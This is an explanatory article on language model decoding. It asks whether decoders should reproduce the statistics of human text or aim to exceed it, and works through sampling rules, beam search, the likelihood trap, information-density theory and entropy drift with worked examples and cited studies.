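# Should Language Model Decoding Imitate Human Text or Aim to Exceed It?

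## How a model's probabilities become text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of alternatives. A second procedure, called decoding, turns these probabilities into text by picking one piece, appending it and starting again. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for anything done at the time of use that turns a model's output distributions into output sequences.

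The same model can produce a repetitive loop under one decoding method and a readable page under another. People who design these methods have had two aims. Some try to reproduce the statistics of human writing, because the model learned from it and readers are used to it. Others try to produce the text that scores best on some measure, such as whether a proof is correct or whether readers prefer a summary.

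### What training aims at

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(y₁ … y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1})

So a program that only ever predicts the next token has, without further work, a probability for every complete text.

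Developers train the model on a large body of mostly human writing. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of writers who choose each continuation. Suppose that in some context 60 writers out of 100 continue with one word and 40 with another. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.42 bits, because its loss is high for the 40 writers who chose the second word.

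The general statement is an identity. Write p for the human distribution and q for the model's:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The left side is the cross-entropy. H(p) is the entropy of human text, which training cannot change. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the model with the lowest cross-entropy is the human distribution itself.

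The distribution that minimises the loss combines the distributions of the many people who wrote the training text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest case, in which one of k experts, chosen uniformly at random, labels each example. The minimiser is then the plain average of the experts' distributions. For ordinary text, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a mixture over hidden authors, each weighted by how well that author fits the text so far. After half a page of contract law, for example, lawyers have most of the weight. But nothing in the loss refers to the world, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. If 40% of the people who would write a given sentence believe a false ending to it, a model that fully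 minimises the loss writes the false ending 40% of the time.

All this assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, still came close to matching people when Kang and colleagues had them continue conversations and compared the results with what people had written. They scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections using MAUVE, which rates the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. MAUVE sorts texts into clusters and compares how each collection is spread across them, so it can miss differences inside a cluster. Versions of the same models tuned as chat assistants scored substantially lower, so tuning had moved them away from the distribution of human text before any decoding method was applied.

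### Surprisal, entropy and the typical set

The loss on a single token is called its surprisal, or information content, and equals −log₂ of the token's probability, in bits. A token with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 0.05 carries about 4.3. The conditional entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's probabilities, given the text so far. It is low after "The capital of France is" and high after "The story begins with". The entropy rate is the conditional entropy averaged per token over a very long text.

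A biased coin shows why these averages matter. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because only one sequence produces that result, while more than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads together account for about 97% of the probability.

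The average surprisal of a flip of this coin is 0.97 bits. The run of 100 heads averages only 0.74 bits per flip, so it is too predictable to be a typical sequence from this coin.

The typical set, which gives "normal product" an exact meaning, contains the sequences of a given length whose average surprisal per symbol is within a small margin of the entropy rate. As sequences grow longer, nearly all the probability falls inside the set, though the most probable sequence is often outside it. In a language model, this means that a long text drawn at random will have about the average surprisal that the model's probabilities imply, while the single most probable text is unusual.

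The theorem applies a little loosely to language models. It requires a process whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in any one long sample, and Meister and colleagues note that a model which ends its texts breaks that condition. A more practical worry is that random draws land in the model's typical set, and the model only approximates human writing. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, point to a known bound on the gap between the model's surprisal on human text and on its own text. The bound loosens as texts get longer, so even a small training error gives little guarantee over a long generation.

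### Six decoding rules and one distribution

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the model gives six continuations these probabilities: tea 0.5, coffee 0.2, cocoa 0.1, water 0.1, broth 0.05, sake 0.05. The conditional entropy is 2.06 bits.

Sampling at temperature 1, also known as ancestral sampling, draws a word with exactly these probabilities. Because of the chain rule, doing this at every step samples whole texts from the model's distribution. None of the other rules here has that property in general. The weakness of ancestral sampling is the tail of unlikely tokens, because a real model gives some probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the total probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from that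 mistake.

Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The probability of "tea" rises from 0.5 to 0.79, that of "sake" falls from 0.05 to under 0.01, and the entropy falls to 1.07 bits. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead.

As T goes to zero, sampling becomes greedy search, which always takes the most likely next word, here "tea". Choosing one word at a time can miss a more probable text. Suppose the most likely word after "tea" has probability 0.3, while "coffee" has a follow-up with probability 0.9. Greedy search picks the "tea" pair, with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and misses the "coffee" pair, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable at each step. With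 two beams it would find the "coffee" pair, but it still isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text overall.

Truncation removes some tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, it keeps tea and coffee, with their probabilities rescaled to 0.71 and 0.29. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the first four words. The difference is clear when one token has nearly all the probability. If tea had 0.97, top-k with k = 2 would still keep a second word, while nucleus sampling would keep only tea.

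| Rule | tea | coffee | cocoa | water | broth | sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Meister and colleagues propose locally typical sampling, which also truncates the distribution but keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the conditional entropy.

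Users can't always choose the sampling settings, because the developers of some models fix them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a similar tool, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p.

### Adding a measure of quality

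Every rule so far looks only at the model's own probabilities. To aim at quality directly, one needs a reward r(x), a number that says how good a text x is. It might come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two cases with the same formula, and it is a short one:

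p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β controls how far the result can move from p, with a larger β keeping it closer. If cocoa has a reward of 2 and the other drinks have 0, then at β = 1 the probability of cocoa rises from 0.10 to 0.45 and that of tea falls to 0.31. Cocoa rises to only 0.15 at β = 4, but to 0.86 at β = 0.5. The other drinks keep the same proportions to each other at every β, so tea stays two and a half times as likely as coffee.

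Why this formula and not some other way of favouring good texts? Because it is the exact solution to a natural trade-off. Look for the distribution q that has the highest average reward minus β times its divergence from p. Substituting the definition of p* gives

E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

and the right-hand side is largest when q equals p*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form back to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

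*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the optimum is a model that emits the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward is perfect. The paper also distinguishes the target, p*, from the means of reaching it. A developer can fine-tune the model until it approximates p*, or leave the model alone and approximate p* while decoding. The crudest way to do this while decoding is to discard unacceptable samples and draw again. Best-of-N decoding (draw N texts, keep the best-scoring one) and minimum Bayes risk decoding (keep the candidate most like the others) also select for quality, without computing the formula.

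Sharpening, the general name for methods such as low temperature that shift probability towards what is already likely, can be seen as a form of reward tilting. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, the formula becomes p raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is a power distribution over whole texts. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) combines temperature and reward in one rule. It shows that the best way to maximise the chance that at least one of k attempts passes a check, while keeping the output varied and plausible under the base model, is to sample each token in proportion to (p · exp(ηV))^(1/T). Here V scores how promising the text is after that token, and η sets how much the score counts. If the log-probability of a text rises linearly with its correctness, V is redundant and sharpening alone is optimal. That is a strong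 assumption, and it can only be tested domain by domain.

### What "imitate" and "exceed" can mean

The strictest kind of imitation is distribution matching, in which the decoder produces each text as often as human writers would. A weaker kind matches only the information profile, which is the way surprisal rises and falls along a text, including its average level. A decoder could match the profile without matching the distribution. For example, if "cocoa" and "water" both have a surprisal of 3.3 bits, a decoder that never writes "cocoa" and writes "water" twice as often would leave the profile unchanged.

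Matching human quality, by contrast, requires only that the texts score as well as human ones on average, so a decoder that wrote the same decent story every time could manage it. Kang and colleagues give an example from a version of the Turing test in which judges picked a GPT model as the human 70% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50%. The judges were telling them apart rather well but mislabeling them, though people often read the result as successful imitation. A program that always gives the most human-seeming reply will beat real people, whose replies vary.

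Whether a decoder exceeds human text also depends on which writers it is compared with. Suppose three writers' texts score 4, 6 and 8 on average, and an ideal model is trained on equal shares of their work. Sampled at temperature 1, the model averages 6, because it reproduces the three writers' work in equal proportions. A decoder that raises this to 7 exceeds the average writer, but it needs more than 8 to exceed the best one, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. Their proof that sampling at temperature 1 can't achieve transcendence relies on the equal shares; they leave open whether a model that gives more weight to the right writer in each context could.

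Sampling at temperature 1 from an ideal model therefore matches human writers in distribution, information profile and average quality. Any decoder that changes the probabilities loses the match in distribution but may improve the text in other ways. Experiments are needed to find out how its text compares with that of the average writer and the best writers, which human errors it removes or keeps, and what the text loses.

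## Why the most probable text reads badly

The case for imitating human statistics arose because beam search, which looks for roughly the most probable text, produced dreadful stories and articles. They were also far more predictable than human writing. Searching for the most probable text had seemed the obvious approach because training raises the probability of human writing, and translation systems had used beam search for years.

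### Loops from beam search

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* measured this on GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers gave the model the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder, and compared them with the human originals. For a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the beam search continuation mentioned a study from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name again and again.

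The comparison used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. The table's last column shows the share of texts that ended with a phrase appearing at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 2.8 | 0.78% |
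| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.7 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 1 | 22.73 | 4.5 | 0.22% |

A human token carried more than six times as much information as a beam search token. The human continuations had far lower probabilities than the ones beam search found, so the problem was not that beam search had missed better texts with even higher probabilities. Loops also reinforce themselves, because for the vast majority of phrases the researchers tried, including random ones, each repetition made the next more probable.

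The paper concluded from these numbers that a good decoder should produce text whose perplexity is close to that of human text. It argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing can't be as predictable as possible, and that larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to change that. Nucleus sampling came closest to the target and had the highest HUSE score, 0.97. HUSE is high when a classifier can't separate machine text from human text using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text is. But a score like this rewards resemblance to human text, so a decoder that wrote noticeably better than people would score lower because its text would be easy to tell apart from theirs.

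As the bottom row of the table shows, GPT-2's plain samples carried almost one bit more information per token than human text, because the model gave too much probability to unlikely words. Nucleus sampling brought the average back to the human level by cutting off the least likely words, a second distortion that roughly cancelled the first.

### The likelihood trap

Those results describe the extremes, and Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the range between them in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They had GPT-2 continue 20-word openings of news articles and picked 100 continuations across a wide range of log-likelihoods. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood until about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers named the likelihood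 trap.

Their examples illustrate the curve. One opening described the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to the 2015 season. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 discussed the team's form sensibly, while a more probable one, at −14, repeated the opening. For an opening about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was a string of garbled names.

Less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability lay in the trap, beyond the turning point, although for some openings nearly half the samples fell there. So over most of what GPT-2 would write when sampled, more probable continuations were better on average.

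Zhang and colleagues found similar results in a larger experiment, which compared 20 decoder settings using almost 10,000 continuations and more than 38,000 paired ratings. Plain sampling at temperature 1 came last by a wide margin, and ratings tended to rise as settings reduced diversity. Raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the decoder ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with different raters.

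They also tried to use the curve directly, with a decoder called selective sampling that favoured whole texts with high probability but discarded any with a log probability above −58. It did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. One likely reason is that a single cutoff doesn't suit every opening. Another is that likelihood leaves out much of what readers notice. When raters compared pairs of continuations with equal likelihood, one sampled at temperature 0.7 and the other at temperature 1, they clearly preferred the one sampled at 0.7.

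### When the likeliest translation is empty

The most probable output ought to read better in translation than in open-ended generation, because the source sentence determines most of what the output has to convey. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. Because every added token lowers a translation's probability, the search can abandon any partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

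"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search, which always finds a model's most probable output, to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was the empty string. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, exact search got 2.1 and beam search with ten beams got 30.3. Beam search's translations were usable largely because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

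An empty string can be more probable than a correct translation. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a thousand to stopping immediately, and a correct translation has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in 44,000, much lower than that of the empty string. This effect should be strongest for long sentences, and the most probable translation was in fact empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

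Stahlberg and Byrne then searched a subset of the sentences for the most probable translation with the same length as the human one. These translations scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. The small gain came from knowing the right length, since exact search at beam search's own lengths also scored 37.0. In this experiment, high probability did no harm once the length was fixed and the search could no longer favor short outputs.

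Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet* that a perfect model could have the same problem. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a tiny share of the training examples are one of ten equally common junk texts. Each good abstract is then so improbable that a junk text becomes the most probable output once junk makes up more than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. At just above that share, a perfect model would almost never produce junk when sampled, but would always produce it under exact search. If there were only 20 good outputs, as for a short sentence to translate, junk would have to make up more than a third of the data.

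Results from real models fit this account. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of it tuned on data that always contained a full response. LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions with a single answer, where the probability isn't split between many good responses. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translations and story endings of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, nearly all were fluent as long as the length left room for a sentence.

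They also describe the reverse case, which is less well known but matters more for the choice between imitating human text and exceeding it. In their example, each word in a set of good 100-word stories is misspelled with a probability of one in ten. A perfect model of these stories, sampled at temperature 1, makes ten spelling mistakes per story on average, and only about one story in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Maximising probability therefore removes the scattered human errors that sampling reproduces at their full rate.

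### The expected-information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues, the group behind locally typical sampling, proposed a single explanation for the inverted U in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (2022). They start from the idea that people use language to pass on information efficiently and reliably. A text with very little information is dull, and one with too much is hard to follow. Text that reads as human should therefore have a total surprisal close to the expected value, which is the entropy of the distribution over texts. The true distribution is unknown, so they estimated its entropy with the model's.

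They tested this on stories from GPT-2 Medium and news summaries from BART, a model for rewriting text. For each task, they generated 200 outputs with each of eight decoder settings. Five people scored each output from 0 to 7, rating stories for fluency and naturalness and summaries for quality and accuracy. For every input, the researchers estimated the entropy from 100 samples and marked a band one standard deviation on either side of it.

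The first test counted how many of the human texts and the three best-rated machine texts for each input fell inside the band. The share was significantly higher than for random samples from the model, at the 0.01 level. In the second test, texts inside the band had higher average ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001). Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper plots them without giving numbers for their size, so it is unclear how much higher the ratings are inside the band.

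The data also mostly cover one side of the hypothesis. They are good evidence that overly predictable text gets poor ratings, but nearly all the decoders lean towards probable text, so fewer than 5% of the outputs were more surprising than the band allows. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they have no representative evidence for such text. The naturalness question also favors human text, because judging whether a text seems to be natural English is close to judging whether a person wrote it.

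The trap also depends on the task. Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, tracked the conditional entropy as a text grew. The entropy stayed nearly level in human Wikipedia text but collapsed when GPT-2 XL continued the same articles under greedy or beam search. In translation and summarisation, beam search mostly stayed within the human range, and its scores were close to the state of the art. Across decoders for the Wikipedia task, the more often the entropy left the human range, the lower the MAUVE score (a correlation of −0.92). But MAUVE measures similarity to human text, so this result links human-like entropy to human-like text, not to quality.

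### Where human text sits on the curve

The published numbers don't support the claim that human text is at the level of surprisal where quality peaks, although both levels are middling.

A rough calculation suggests that the best-rated GPT-2 continuations were more predictable than average human writing. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 12.38 on human text, which works out to a log-likelihood of about −75 for 30 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the same size of GPT-2 and continuations of the same length, and found that ratings peaked at −58. The gap is only approximate because the prompts differed and the calculation assumes natural logarithms.

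The curve doesn't show that human writing is worse than GPT-2's, because it describes only GPT-2's continuations, and nobody rated human ones alongside them. Human writers usually have a reason for choosing an unexpected word, whereas GPT-2's unexpected words were often mistakes. The peak may be where GPT-2 made the fewest mistakes of both kinds, in which case a better model would have a different curve.

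Newer evidence from fiction puts the peak in quality on the other side, above the average surprisal of human text. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used 28 open models to measure surprisal in published stories, workshop stories and machine continuations. Quality rose only slightly with surprisal, with average correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for machine text. About a third of the comparisons showed an inverted U, and for human passages its peak lay about two standard deviations above the mean surprisal, well beyond what a decoder matching the human average would reach. However, the curvature explained less than 1% of the variation, and the quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, so this is weak evidence for any particular peak.

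People preferred human text to model text in the direct comparisons. In the evaluations by Meister and colleagues, human text ranked first outright in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. In the remaining 37%, text from GPT-2 Medium or BART ranked first. Both are weak models, so these results don't show that human text is the best possible.

Text can also resemble human writing and still read badly. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compares ratings of text with how easily a detector could recognise it as machine-written from two simple statistics. At some settings, contrastive search, which penalises tokens too similar to the text before them, produced text that the detector could barely distinguish from human writing. Yet contrastive search received an average rating of only 2.30 out of 5, compared with 2.00 for beam search and 3.26 for human text.

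### Repetition in current models

The GPT-2 figures are out of date, because looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models. The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

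Researchers gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. A small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose outputs it learned from, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so most of the small model's looping comes from errors in learning.

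Pipis and colleagues show how such an error can arise. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher always moves forward. But if the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five. Each gets 0.14, so going back, still at 0.3, is always the most likely move. A small model trained on this kind of path-finding puzzle reached the goal in 5.48% of greedy attempts, compared with 20% for guessing.

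Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't correct the error. In a version of the puzzle whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model's solutions at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The puzzle also reproduced the old feedback effect. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of repeating a loop climbed towards 1 once it had begun.

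Developers' advice reflects the same problem. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially in complex mathematics and reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that other developers usually suggest between 0.6 and 1. Tuning has already moved these models away from human text, so following this advice does not return them to imitating people.

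Probability still helps to weed out bad answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested how well a cutoff on log-probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Raising the cutoff helped up to −2.5, made little difference from there to −1.0, and hurt beyond that. The paper concludes that it is better to require a minimum probability than to maximise it. The decline above −1.0 is weaker evidence against maximising than it seems, because a very strict cutoff also rejects correct answers. In mathematics, sampling that favours likely solutions has raised accuracy.

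## Matching the information rate of human writing

Nucleus sampling brought GPT-2 near the human information rate only because two distortions happened to cancel, so several researchers have tried to build decoders that target the human rate directly. These differ mainly in what they measure and in the source of their target rate.

### Keeping each word near its expected surprisal

Locally typical sampling, the decoder that Meister and colleagues proposed, chooses each token in five steps:

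1. Compute the conditional entropy H of the model's distribution over the next token.
2. Rank all tokens by the distance between their surprisal and H, closest first.
3. Keep tokens from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they sum to one.
5. Draw a token.

Nucleus sampling differs only in the second step, where it ranks tokens by probability. The earlier drinks example, where H is 2.06 bits, shows how much this difference matters.

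| | tea | coffee | cocoa | water | broth | sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal in bits | 1.00 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Distance from H | 1.06 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Output at τ = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at τ = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

"Coffee" ranks first, and its probability of 0.2 is enough to reach the threshold by itself when τ = 0.2. The decoder therefore always writes "coffee" at that setting, even though "tea" is the most likely word. At τ = 0.9 it keeps four words, the same four that nucleus sampling keeps with a threshold of 0.9.

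The rule sometimes keeps the most likely token. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one word, H and that word's surprisal are both close to zero, so both decoders keep it. The decoders differ when H is high and τ is low.

Locally typical sampling evaluates each token separately, not the average over a whole text, so despite its name it doesn't sample from the typical set. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the surprisal of heads differs from the entropy by 0.23 bits and that of tails by 0.35 bits. For any τ up to 0.6, the method therefore keeps only heads and produces the run of 100 heads, which lies outside the typical set.

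### Do people write at an even rate?

Meister and colleagues justify their rule with the uniform information density hypothesis from psycholinguistics. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) quotes the linguist T. Florian Jaeger's version: when people can encode a message in several ways, they prefer the way that spreads the information more evenly, other things being equal.

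*Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for conveying information at a steady rate. Speech and writing work like a noisy channel with limited capacity. The listener makes mistakes if the speaker packs in more information than the listener can process, and both waste time if the speaker packs in less. So the best policy is to keep the rate steady, just below the limit.

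The best-known evidence comes from the optional "that" in English sentences such as "she confirmed (that) we were ill". Suppose a clause follows "confirmed" one time in eight, and one such clause in eight starts with "we". Without "that", the word "we" conveys both that a clause has begun and what its subject is, which takes 6 bits. With "that", each of the two words carries about 3 bits. If speakers spread information evenly, they should say "that" more often when the clause is hard to predict. Jaeger and Levy (2006) found this pattern in *Speakers Optimize Information Density Through Syntactic Reduction*, and it held after they controlled for a wide variety of other variables.

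People also seem to notice when information is spread unevenly through other people's sentences. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) found that such sentences were rated less acceptable. It also found that information rates probably tend most strongly towards an average for the whole language, rather than for the sentence or document.

But this is a fairly loose tendency. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) describes a comparison in which real word orders spread information more evenly than most invented ones, though only linguistically implausible grammars were perfectly even. Tsipidi and colleagues found that surprisal in English and Spanish documents moves up and down within a band, and that some of this movement is predictable from how clauses, sentences and paragraphs nest. They also point out that rhyme and metre may make an uneven rate more pleasing.

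A bigger gap between the hypothesis and the decoder is that Jaeger's version is about how speakers phrase a message they already have, while a decoder choosing between "tea" and "coffee" is choosing the message. The evidence about "that" doesn't suggest that people change their message because it would be too predictable.

Meister and colleagues offer direct evidence. In human text from three tasks, the differences between each word's surprisal and the model's conditional entropy at that point clustered around zero. An average near zero is weak support, because conditional entropy is by definition the model's expected surprisal. Any model with well-calibrated uncertainty will therefore produce that average on human text, however people write. The clustering is more informative, but many words could still be far from the conditional entropy, and *The Truncation Blind Spot* has measured which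 human words typical sampling excludes.

### Ratings of stories and summaries

To test the decoder, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories people had written in response to prompts, and used a version of BART trained to summarise news. For each task, they took 200 examples from each decoder, and five crowdworkers rated each one from 1 to 5. The workers judged stories on fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries on fluency and relevance.

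The table gives some of the results for stories. Perplexity is calculated under the model that wrote the text, and repetition measures how often a word has appeared shortly before.

| Text | Perplexity | MAUVE | Repetition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.33 | – | 0.28 | 4.12 |
| Temperature 1 | 25.67 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 7.07 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 4.13 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 11.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 4.13 |
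| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 11.59 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 4.13 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 14.25 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 4.15 |

The ratings barely differ, and each has a standard error of 0.02, so typical sampling's lead could easily be chance. The paper attributes these results to GPT-2 Large, but the combined ratings match the separate scores it lists for GPT-2 Medium. The scores it lists for GPT-2 Large average 4.40 for Mirostat (a decoder that holds perplexity near a fixed target), 4.39 for human stories, and 4.38 for typical sampling at τ = 0.2.

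The abstract claims only competitive quality and less repetition than top-k and nucleus sampling. The reduction in repetition depends on the settings. On stories, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 repeats as little as typical sampling, and sampling at temperature 1 repeats less than either. A more solid advantage of typical sampling is that repetition stayed near the human level for most values of τ, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling produced far more.

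In the last row of the table, typical sampling at τ = 0.2 came closest of all the decoders tested to the perplexity of human stories, but it also had the lowest MAUVE score. It nearly matched the average information rate of human stories while moving away from the distribution of human text.

For summaries, the information rate seemed to matter little. Beam search produced summaries with a perplexity of 1.39, or about 0.5 bits per token, compared with 10.29, or 3.4 bits, for human summaries. It got the highest rating, 4.35, ahead of typical sampling at τ = 0.95 with 4.32, human summaries with 4.31 and nucleus sampling with 4.26. With standard errors of 0.03, the order at the top is uncertain, but beam search clearly did no worse than the others at a seventh of the human information rate.

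### How small errors grow over a long text

Plain sampling misses the human rate because a model's small errors about the next token build up over a long text.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared models' uncertainty on human text with their uncertainty on text they had generated. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own, a rise of nearly 1.4 bits per token. Uncertainty also drifted upward in three other models, including older designs.

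A language model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output. If it picks a strange word, the text so far resembles its training data less, so its next prediction is less certain and another strange word becomes more likely.

Braverman and colleagues describe a worst case that shows how little a serious flaw may raise the training loss. In this case, a model writes exactly like people, except that at every token it has a small chance of switching permanently to random tokens. If that chance is one in 1,000 and texts are 1,000 tokens long, the flaw raises the loss on human text by at most 0.0015 bits per token, which is too little to notice. But 63% of the generated texts become random before the end, and on average 37% of a text is random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each random token carries 15.6 bits. If human text carries 4 bits per token,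 the model's own text averages about 8.

Larger models still have this problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy on their own text kept rising. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, though larger models did better on programs.

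Their explanation is that rare words keep appearing however much training data there is. In a simplified model, a text derails when the decoder picks a word that appeared only once in training. If word frequencies follow a power law with exponent s, the chance of picking such a word is proportional to m^(1/s − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For the programs, s was about 1.5, so a thousand times more data would make the chance ten times smaller. For the stories, s was about 1.1, so the same increase would only roughly halve it. The measured trends were close to these predictions, although three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

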